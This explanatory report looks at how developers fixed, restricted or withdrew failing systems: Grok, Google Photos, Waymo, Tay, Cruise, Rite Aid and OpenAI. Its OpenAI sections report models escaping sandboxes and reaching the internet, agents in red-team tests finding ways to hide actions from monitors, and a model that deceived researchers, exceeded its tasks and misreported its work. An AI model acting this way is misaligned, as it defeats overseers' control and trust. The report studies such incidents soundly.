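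It is unclear from these episodes whether such posts became rarer, because xAI hasn't said how many replies Grok writes or how many are antisemitic. Babel's *Дослідження* reports that the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six leading models in more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025, scoring how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist material. Grok came last with 21 points out of 100, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude, scored 80. A model that fails to rebut a hateful claim won't necessarily volunteer one, and there is no matching score from before July, but the result still fits Musk's view that the problem went deeper than the prompt.

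### Google's block on the label "gorilla"

In June 2015, the software engineer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by their content, had labelled concert photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, "gorilla". Alciné described the incident in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*.

Google apologised. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), the company attributed the error to too few photographs of Black people in its training data. It stopped applying the label to groups of photos and promised longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. The block looked like an interim action to protect users while Google repaired the model.

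The block was still in place more than two years later. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images, including many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words. Searches for baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans still worked, and users could find a capuchin monkey if they left out the word "monkey".

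*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, May 2023) reported a smaller test with 44 images. Google's app found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans. Google had apparently widened the block since 2018, as its spokesperson said the app no longer labelled anything as a monkey or ape. The company had decided that the benefit of labelling them didn't outweigh the risk of harm. Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates, although a search for "gorilla" returned a picture of Gorilla Tape because the word was on the packaging.

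The latest available report, Museum of Failure's undated exhibit page *Google PHOTOS*, says the block is still in place "nearly a decade later" but doesn't mention a new test. The last good evidence is therefore from 2023, eight years after the original failure.

Google's decision makes more sense given the scale of the app, which had 500 million users when WIRED tested it. Suppose the company had retrained the model until it mislabelled only one in 100 million photographs of people. If each user uploaded one such photograph, Google should expect five offensive labels, and the chance of none would be less than 1 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of none would require an error rate of about 1 in 10 billion. Engineers could not realistically build a test set large enough to confirm a rate that low, but they can check in minutes that a word is on the blocked list.

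Blocking the label "gorilla" gives a miss rate of zero for that label, but a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent for real gorillas, because the block also removes every correct label. Google could accept such a high rate because few people need to search their photos for apes. The same policy would be unreasonable for the label "dog", which many more people search for.

The block also hides whether Google fixed the underlying fault. Users would see no label whether a retrained model can now tell people and apes apart or still confuses them. The block doesn't cover failures outside the list, either. When WIRED uploaded more than 10,000 pictures from facial-recognition research and searched for "African american", the only result was a picture of a grazing antelope.

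### Fixed labels and open-ended instructions

Google Photos chooses labels from a list its engineers control, so they can delete a label and know that no photo will receive it. Grok can write any sentence, so xAI has no single entry for antisemitism to delete. Blocking the word "Hitler" would stop Grok from answering ordinary history questions, and it wouldn't have stopped the French post about typhus unless that post contained the name.

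xAI's instructions had to work for posts that nobody at the company had read yet. A learned filter has the same problem. It can recognise harmful sentences that no one has listed, but only with some misses and false alarms, while a fixed list makes neither kind of error about the exact words on it and offers no protection against anything else.

Three cases can't establish how often either kind of fix succeeds, especially since they became famous because something went badly wrong. Many prompt patches may have worked without attracting attention. But however many cases there are, a block on a fixed label is easier to verify, because engineers can inspect it directly, while they can only check a sample of an instruction's effects.

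A developer can sometimes turn an open-ended problem into a fixed one. The online shop, for example, could have its chatbot answer refund questions only by showing the official refund page. The chatbot could then no longer explain the terms in its own words or apply them to an unusual purchase, much as Google's users could no longer find gorillas. The shop would also need a reliable way to detect refund questions. If it used a learned classifier, the unrestricted chatbot would still answer any questions the classifier missed. Limiting the chatbot to approved pages for every question would avoid that weakness, but it would remove most of the reasons for using a language model.

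## What happened after Waymo's software fix for passing school buses?

In autumn 2025, driverless cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, kept illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo faced much the same choice as the online shop. It could change the software and keep driving near the buses, or it could keep its cars away from them until it knew that the change worked. Waymo chose the first option, and its cars continued to pass stopped buses. The following spring, when the cars drove into floodwater and freeway roadworks, Waymo restricted where they could go while it worked on the software.

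### The Atlanta incident and the November update

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began its inquiry with an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a bus that was letting children off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A Waymo car with no safety operator on board approached from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and down its left side past the stop arm.

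Waymo's first explanation was that the bus's lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle, according to a Reuters report that The Autopian quotes. NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo later gave a different explanation in the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it filed with NHTSA. Its software has long included features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while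 the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

On this account, the failure was a regression, because an update to one part of the software made an older feature misbehave. Waymo's engineers identified it in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing buses. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. The update also changed other behaviour around school buses, but Waymo didn't describe those changes.

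The fix counts as an intermediate action on the Action Hierarchy, but its system-safety rank is unclear because Waymo doesn't say whether the new priority is a fixed rule or something the system learned. The company's chronology includes no interim action. If the August release caused the failure, returning to the previous version might have stopped it during the 18 days between the committee's decision and the end of the installation.

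### The Austin school district's request

Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded many of the violations. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the city's school district, Austin ISD, reports 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

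The district also pointed out that five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. That statement was premature, because Waymo had only begun installing the updates that day and didn't finish until 17 November. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* dates the latest violation in the district's account to 14 November. Some or all of the five cars may therefore still have had the old software, which makes these violations weaker evidence against the fix than they seem.

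Violations after 17 November are a fairer test of the fix. The first known one in Austin came on 1 December, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) of NHTSA asked whether Waymo had stopped service at the times the district wanted, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo refused to suspend service. It believed its recent software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

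To help, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers in early December, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the safety engineer Phil Koopman, quotes a statement in which Waymo said it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data could help the cars recognise more kinds of signal. But a few hours in a car park could cover few of the road layouts, traffic conditions and viewing angles found on the street, so the session had the same coverage problem as retraining on a narrow set of examples.

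Two or three more violations followed the session, according to the district's transport director. By mid-January the total was 24.

The count had therefore risen by five in a little over eight weeks, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 before. But that period included school holidays. If they took up three of the weeks, the old rate would have produced about eight violations in the remaining time, with roughly an 18 per cent chance of five or fewer even if nothing had improved. The winter figures therefore show that the update didn't eliminate the failure, but not whether it reduced the failure rate.

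### The December recall was not a second fix

Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December and filed the report on 10 December. A recall is the formal procedure by which a manufacturer declares a safety defect and its remedy, which can be a software update. The remedy here was the November update, which every affected car had by 17 November, so the recall changed nothing in the cars.

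News reports have often blurred the timing of the software update and the recall. Education Week (2026), for instance, reports that violations continued after Waymo issued the December recall and updated the software, as if the two had happened together. Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, counts the update and the recall as two failed attempts at a fix, but Waymo's own chronology contains only one. One repair that left some failures in place would be less damning to the company's record than two.

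Waymo had recalled superseded software before. In May 2025 it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) with NHTSA, recalling 1,212 vehicles but covering only software versions that preceded its 7 November 2024 release.

The December recall still had some value because it put Waymo's explanation of the cause on the public record and set a date, 17 November, after which the failure should have stopped.

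### Does the stated cause match the videos?

Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation doesn't match the videos. Waymo described cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus and then moved off too soon. Koopman writes that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down. He adds that the cars that did stop and then go on were generally not moving out of the bus's way, and that a waiting car can't delay a bus with its stop arm out, because the bus isn't about to move.

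Other evidence supports his first point. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that some cars didn't stop before approaching the bus. In a December video, the car stopped only briefly, after committing the violation, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

His other two points are less convincing. Waymo says the software *wrongly* concluded that its car was in the way, and a person watching the video wouldn't see an obstruction that existed only in the software's predictions. This could well be true of the cars that stopped and then moved off, while the cars that never slowed may have had some other fault.

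The counts also suggest more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour in its recall report, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 14 November. Waymo may not have received citations for the other seven or more, but if it did, it must have attributed them to something else. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) says the Atlanta school district reported six cases "since May". If any happened before the August release, that release can't have caused them.

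Koopman also suspects the underlying problem is that Waymo has moved to end-to-end machine learning, in which one learned system turns sensor data into driving decisions. He expects such systems to do well in ordinary driving but to be hard to correct in unusual situations. Waymo hasn't confirmed the change, so this is speculation. If he is right, the November update had the same weakness as retraining.

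### The remote worker who answered "No"

An incident on 12 January 2026 had yet another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigation agency separate from NHTSA, published preliminary findings in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to the remote assistance staff who advise the company's cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and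 nobody crashed.

In this case, the car stopped for the bus and stayed stopped until a person gave it wrong information. That is not the software failure the recall report describes, so even a perfect repair of the fault in the August release would not have prevented this violation.

The software contributed because it needed help to tell whether the signals were active. A full diagnosis would also cover the worker, what the worker could see on the screen, and the design decision that allowed one mistaken answer to send the car past the bus. Blaming only the worker would repeat the "human error" explanation that the National Patient Safety Foundation rejects. The NTSB hasn't explained why the worker gave the wrong answer. If the video was unclear, for example, telling staff to look more carefully would achieve little.

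NHTSA had already raised the possibility of such a problem. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, defined the system under investigation to include anything relevant "on or off the vehicle". The agency asked what part remote assistance played around stopped buses, and what criteria the software or a remote worker could use to decide that a car might proceed. Waymo's recall a week later covered only the driving software.

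The table lists some possible responses to the January incident, graded by analogy with the Action Hierarchy. Waymo has not announced any of them.

| Possible action | What must still work every time | Medical grade |
|---|---|---|
| Remind remote workers to check for active signals | One worker's attention | Weaker |
| Require two workers to answer "No" independently before the car moves | At least one of the two workers | Intermediate |
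| Keep the car stopped whenever its own sensors detect active signals, whatever the worker answers | The car's detection of the signals | Intermediate |
| Treat every stopped school bus as loading, and wait | The car's recognition of a school bus | Intermediate |
| Keep cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times | The timetable and the software that enforces it | Stronger |

The third action might not have helped on 12 January, since the car sent its question because it was uncertain about the signals. The fourth, which Koopman suggests, avoids that problem because a car only has to recognise the bus, but cars would sometimes wait behind parked buses.

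### Koopman's case for excluding school buses

Austin asked Waymo to take the last action in the table, and Koopman also supports it. Waymo's deployment scope, which the industry calls an "operational design domain", included streets with stopped school buses. Koopman argues that after the cars repeatedly mishandled these encounters, Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from the scope until it could show school districts that it had solved the problem.

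His test is that a robotaxi should handle any specific situation at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. If it can't do this in a clear-cut situation, the company should keep it out of that situation, however well it drives elsewhere.

Koopman suggests that Waymo could stop service at the times the district named, avoid known bus routes, or keep away from scheduled stops around the times buses are due. He notes that school districts publish their stops and that Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. He also suggests putting safety drivers in cars that operate near buses, and says that a car that meets a bus anyway should shut down safely.

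These measures depend to different degrees on the software that had been failing. A car kept in its depot until 9:30 a.m. doesn't need to recognise anything, whereas one that shuts down when it meets a school bus must first identify the bus and then stop somewhere that doesn't create a new danger. Excluding certain hours or streets would therefore be the stronger action. It would still miss some buses, such as those on midday school trips, so Waymo would need to keep improving the software for those encounters.

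The restriction would also have been expensive, because the two periods add up to more than eight hours of each school day and include the times when many people commute.

### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Waymo answered the criticism largely with its overall safety record. According to figures in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), its cars had 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR adds that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that by November 2026, Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at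 95 per cent.

These figures are impressive and relevant to whether a city is better off with robotaxis, but they can't show whether the November update worked, because they average over every kind of driving. A driver who rarely crashes can still be bad at stopping for school buses. Crash rates also leave out dangerous manoeuvres that don't cause a crash. Scripps News describes a CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly drove dangerously or struggled with obstacles, though Waymo called the problems largely isolated. Koopman adds that Waymo drove most of its 100 million miles with earlier versions of the software, so those miles are doubtful evidence about the version in use.

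In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the school bus updates had brought the cars "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo was more cautious in the January statement that Koopman quotes, saying only that it was "invested in demonstrating" performance better than that of human drivers and that it had seen material improvement since the update.

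Koopman thinks the cars are much worse than people at stopping for school buses. He compares 24 violations by a fleet of 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars, with a rough figure of 1 per cent for Austin's human drivers. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi probably spends far more of the day on the road than a family car does and so meets more buses. A fair comparison would divide violations by the number of stopped buses each group met. According to Education Week, Waymo claims that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, which suggests that violations are rare per encounter. But without a human rate measured in the same way, this doesn't show that the cars do better than people. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't include the figures.

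Koopman compares how people and Waymo's cars respond to correction. About 98 per cent of people ticketed for passing an Austin school bus in the first semester didn't receive a second ticket. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fix prompted by one violation could in principle apply to all of them, but the violations continued.

Vishay Nihalani, a product manager at Waymo, told ABC News that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars also had to follow the rules, according to Good Morning America. He also said that people shouldn't expect perfection.

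The school bus failure described in the recall caused no collisions. NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and the crash doesn't appear to have involved a school bus.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, nearly a year after the update, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, and it wants to find out what caused them.

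This is the best evidence that the failure came back, if the failure is defined as a Waymo car passing a school bus that has its signals on. It doesn't show that the update had no effect, because the periods before and after the fix differ so much in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished installing the fix, while NHTSA's incidents from after the fix cover almost a year.

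NHTSA's notice doesn't give the totals, so the monthly rate of incidents may have fallen sharply or not at all. Austin and Atlanta had reported 25 incidents between them by mid-November 2025. If NHTSA's total includes all of these and no other early ones, there must have been at least 26 later incidents for them to be the majority. Going from 25 incidents in two months to 26 in the next twelve would be a fall of more than 80 per cent in the monthly rate, even before allowing for changes in fleet size. If there were 150 later incidents, the rate would not have fallen at all.

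Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging. Roughly 20 weeks of school passed between the start of April and the opening of the query. At the previous winter's pace, Austin alone would have recorded about 18 violations in that time. If the district kept using its cameras and issuing tickets as before, the lack of citations is unlikely to be due to luck.

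But the improvement came too late to be credited to the November update alone, since Waymo's statement implies that citations continued until about March. A later change to the software, to remote assistance or to where the cars drive probably ended them, but Waymo hasn't identified it. Some incidents may also go uncited, because a camera or a police officer has to catch the car.

Whether the November fix failed therefore depends on how the failure is defined. If the failure is a car moving off because its software wrongly determines that it is blocking a priority vehicle, the fix may have worked completely. NHTSA's December questions used a much broader definition: passing a school bus at any time while the stop arm is out. By that definition, the 12 January incident was a recurrence, even though the car stopped first and a person told it to go.

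### Floods and freeway construction zones

Waymo responded differently after an empty car entered a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026. The car had detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down before driving in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo introduced weather-related controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo described these restrictions as an interim remedy while it developed a final one.

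The restriction relied on Waymo predicting where water would be, rather than on the cars making better decisions about it, and the prediction may have been incomplete. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April limits applied only to faster roads, so these may have been slower streets that Waymo had left open to its cars. Electrek (2026) reported in May that Waymo expected to resume service in San Antonio that week, after a review of its flood monitoring and safety procedures. Waymo was still developing the final software remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May.

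Waymo twice restricted its cars' freeway driving because of problems in construction zones, and lifted the restriction both times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) first describes six cars in Phoenix, Arizona, that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had put in place measures to improve its cars' awareness of freeway closures and their response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could find and address the root causes.

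Waymo gave two causes: some cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, and others had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the explanation for the school buses. In both cases the software ranked a sensible aim, such as not blocking a bus or avoiding a hazard, above a rule that should have come first. Waymo corrected the priority for school buses in November 2025, but this evidently didn't fix the same kind of mistake on freeways.

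The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone. This repair was broader than the first one in April and followed an explicit search for root causes.

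It lasted about 19 weeks. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped its commercial freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

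Waymo pointed out that the construction zone incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, but they repeated the failure that the June recall was meant to correct. Nobody has published how many construction zones the cars passed correctly between June and November, so the software may have made the failure much rarer.

While the restriction was in force, no driverless car could enter a freeway construction zone, regardless of how well its software handled cones. That protection ended when Waymo returned to freeways and relied on the software again. In April and June, Waymo decided when its repairs were good enough, but under the November ban the DMV decides. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back.

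## When have developers removed, withdrawn or restricted a system?

Developers sometimes withdraw a system after a failure, although Xiao and colleagues found that a product or feature was discontinued after only 4.4 per cent of the incidents they studied. Waymo's freeway restrictions were milder, and the company lifted them twice when it thought its software was ready. Several of the best-known withdrawals also began as temporary measures.

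### Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within 24 hours, a group of users had found a way to make it post offensive messages. Microsoft suspended Tay's account, which had by then tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

Microsoft had the weaker safeguards in place before it launched Tay. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft says it had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the chatbot under various conditions. It had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. As with the attacks on the Go program, people looking for a weakness found one that the developers' tests had missed.

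Taking Tay offline was the strongest action available because it stopped the chatbot from posting, but Microsoft presented it as temporary. The company said it was already working on the specific vulnerability, and would look to bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent". Fixing the vulnerability was a much narrower aim than anticipating malicious intent. Engineers can check that a known trick no longer works, but Microsoft admitted that it couldn't predict every possible misuse without learning from mistakes. It also gave no test or date for Tay's return, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had met its own condition.

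Withdrawing Tay probably did Microsoft little harm apart from embarrassment. The chatbot was a two-day-old entertainment product, and no other service is known to have depended on it. Microsoft also had another chatbot, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users in China, and announced no change to it. The company kept testing chatbots on the public, which it said was often necessary to improve them.

### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

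In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. A driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), then dragged her along the road, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. California suspended Cruise's operating permits, KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reports. Cruise paused its ride-hailing service and later that year recalled its cars to update their software. The cars therefore weren't carrying passengers while engineers worked on the fix, whereas Waymo kept its cars driving in the school bus case.

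For more than a year, GM's executives insisted that the robotaxis would soon be back on the streets, as Mathews (2024) reported in Fortune, but on 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding them. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) attributes the decision to the time and money needed to expand the business and to an increasingly competitive market. GM expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year. The announcement doesn't mention the collision, the permits or the recall.

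If GM's account is complete, closing the service wasn't a corrective action, because GM didn't do it to prevent another collision. It still prevented any further failures by Cruise's own robotaxis. The collision may also have contributed to the commercial problems. Cruise couldn't build a driverless taxi business in California without permits, and according to AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024), it had to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the dragging. But Cruise was losing money anyway, so the order of events doesn't show how much the collision mattered.

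GM moved Cruise's technical staff into its work on driver assistance, mainly Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep their eyes on the road. More than 20 GM models already had the feature, and customers were driving over 10 million miles a month with it. This replacement has its own risk because it relies on the driver's attention, as Tesla's Autopilot did in the 2016 Florida crash. GM also kept the long-term goal of fully autonomous cars for private owners, so it may bring driverless operation back in a different product.

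### The ban on Rite Aid's facial recognition

From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to warn staff about customers it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued the company in December 2023. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent people as a result. The system flagged some people at dozens of stores across the country. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

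Rite Aid had tried at least one weaker fix. It switched to a version that let employees report a "bad match" and told them to use this function, but according to the FTC it did nothing to make sure they did. The fix depended entirely on staff remembering to report errors, which they could do only after the system had flagged the wrong person. The FTC also accused Rite Aid of neglecting much more basic measures by never testing the system's accuracy before using it, failing to keep out blurred or otherwise poor photographs, and not tracking how often matches were false. By the FTC's account, Rite Aid hadn't exhausted the intermediate actions before the FTC demanded a strong one.

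The parties settled, and a federal judge signed the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2024) in February 2024. For five years, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for security or surveillance in its shops, pharmacies or online retail platforms, or help anyone else to do so there. The order makes exceptions for identifying employees who have consented and for some medical uses. Staff can still use ordinary security cameras to watch for shoplifters, provided that no software uses the pictures to match faces.

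Rite Aid also had 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had used and any models or algorithms derived from them. This makes the removal much harder to reverse, because Rite Aid would have to build or buy a new system when the ban ends rather than switch the old one back on. Even then, the FTC order would require it to stop using any such system if it couldn't control the risks to consumers.

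In the settlement, Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores. The FTC put the number of stores in the hundreds. Rite Aid and the FTC agree that the company had stopped using the technology about three years before the lawsuit.

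The FTC settlement therefore barred Rite Aid for five years from bringing back a system it had already abandoned voluntarily. Until then, the company could have reversed its decision at any time. Rite Aid paid no fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. That may have made a ban more attractive.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

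In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other computers. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

A second incident followed 23 days later, on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training again. This pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

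OpenAI used the time to test its defences by having teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) try to break out of the research environments. The agents found services that OpenAI had set up incorrectly and previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Some of these weaknesses let the agents leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. The models now train without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

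A training pause is an interim action, like switching off the MRI magnet, so any lasting protection has to come from what the developer changes before restarting. About three weeks after OpenAI's first pause ended, another model got past its restrictions, so the changes OpenAI had made by then weren't enough to prevent that. Those changes may still have fixed the cause of the first escape, if the configuration error in September was a separate problem.

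The ban on internet access is a better candidate for a corrective action, because OpenAI kept it after training resumed. It is also stronger than training a model not to look for a way out, since it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. But engineers have to set up the barrier correctly, and a configuration error let the research model through in September. The ban therefore ranks with the locked door to the MRI room, below measures that remove the hazard.

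ANI quotes OpenAI as saying that its tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. That doesn't rule out a route that takes more effort, or an easy one that the monitors would notice, so the protection depends partly on the monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, they hadn't verified the fixes.

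OpenAI's tests revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't published a new version. The correction didn't protect users until an updated version came out months later.

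### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, while training was still paused, news broke that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model also hadn't met safety standards. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done.

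The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is at least consistent with OpenAI's promise, after the flattering GPT-4o update, to let behaviour problems block a release. This time the company acted before customers had the model, so they never encountered its failures. They also still had the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in September.

OpenAI announced a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the news about GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The release came days before OpenAI's rival Anthropic was due to go public.

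By holding back GPT-6.1, OpenAI has completely prevented that model from exceeding its authority when customers use it. Whether this was a lasting corrective action for Astra models in general depends on how GPT-6.2 behaves. Bloomberg reports that GPT-6.2 follows users' directions more closely when it makes slides and spreadsheets, and that OpenAI says it beat an Anthropic model on a test of professional work. Neither result shows whether it does things that users haven't authorised or reports honestly on what it has done.

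Holding back a release also leaves the risks inside the company in place. Both incidents that led to training pauses involved models the public couldn't use, and withholding GPT-6.1 from customers would not have helped prevent incidents like those.

### Studies of abandoned systems

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 systems that critics wanted the owners to abandon, including chatbots, hiring tools and programs that allocate welfare benefits. Some were machine learning models and others followed hand-written rules. The owners had abandoned 24 of them. A system sold to many customers counted as abandoned if at least one had dropped it.

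Owners ended most of the 24 without being forced to by a court or regulator, though some of these owners were under heavy pressure. For example, Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years running a trial of a model that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it. By then, the story had also led a US senator to ask the department about racial bias.

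Legal routes were slower, and every case that depended on a court or an existing regulator took several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut the home care budgets of disabled and low-income people, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they won a settlement. Johnson and colleagues found that new laws banning a specific type of system worked much faster. They cite Rite Aid as an example of a ban by a regulator, but the company had stopped using its system years earlier, so the case is better evidence of how long a ban takes than of how long a harmful system stays in use.

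Many owners tried to repair a system before giving it up. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on the effects that failed AI systems leave behind, describes how Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool after concluding that it couldn't reliably correct the tool's gender bias. A reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018, though.

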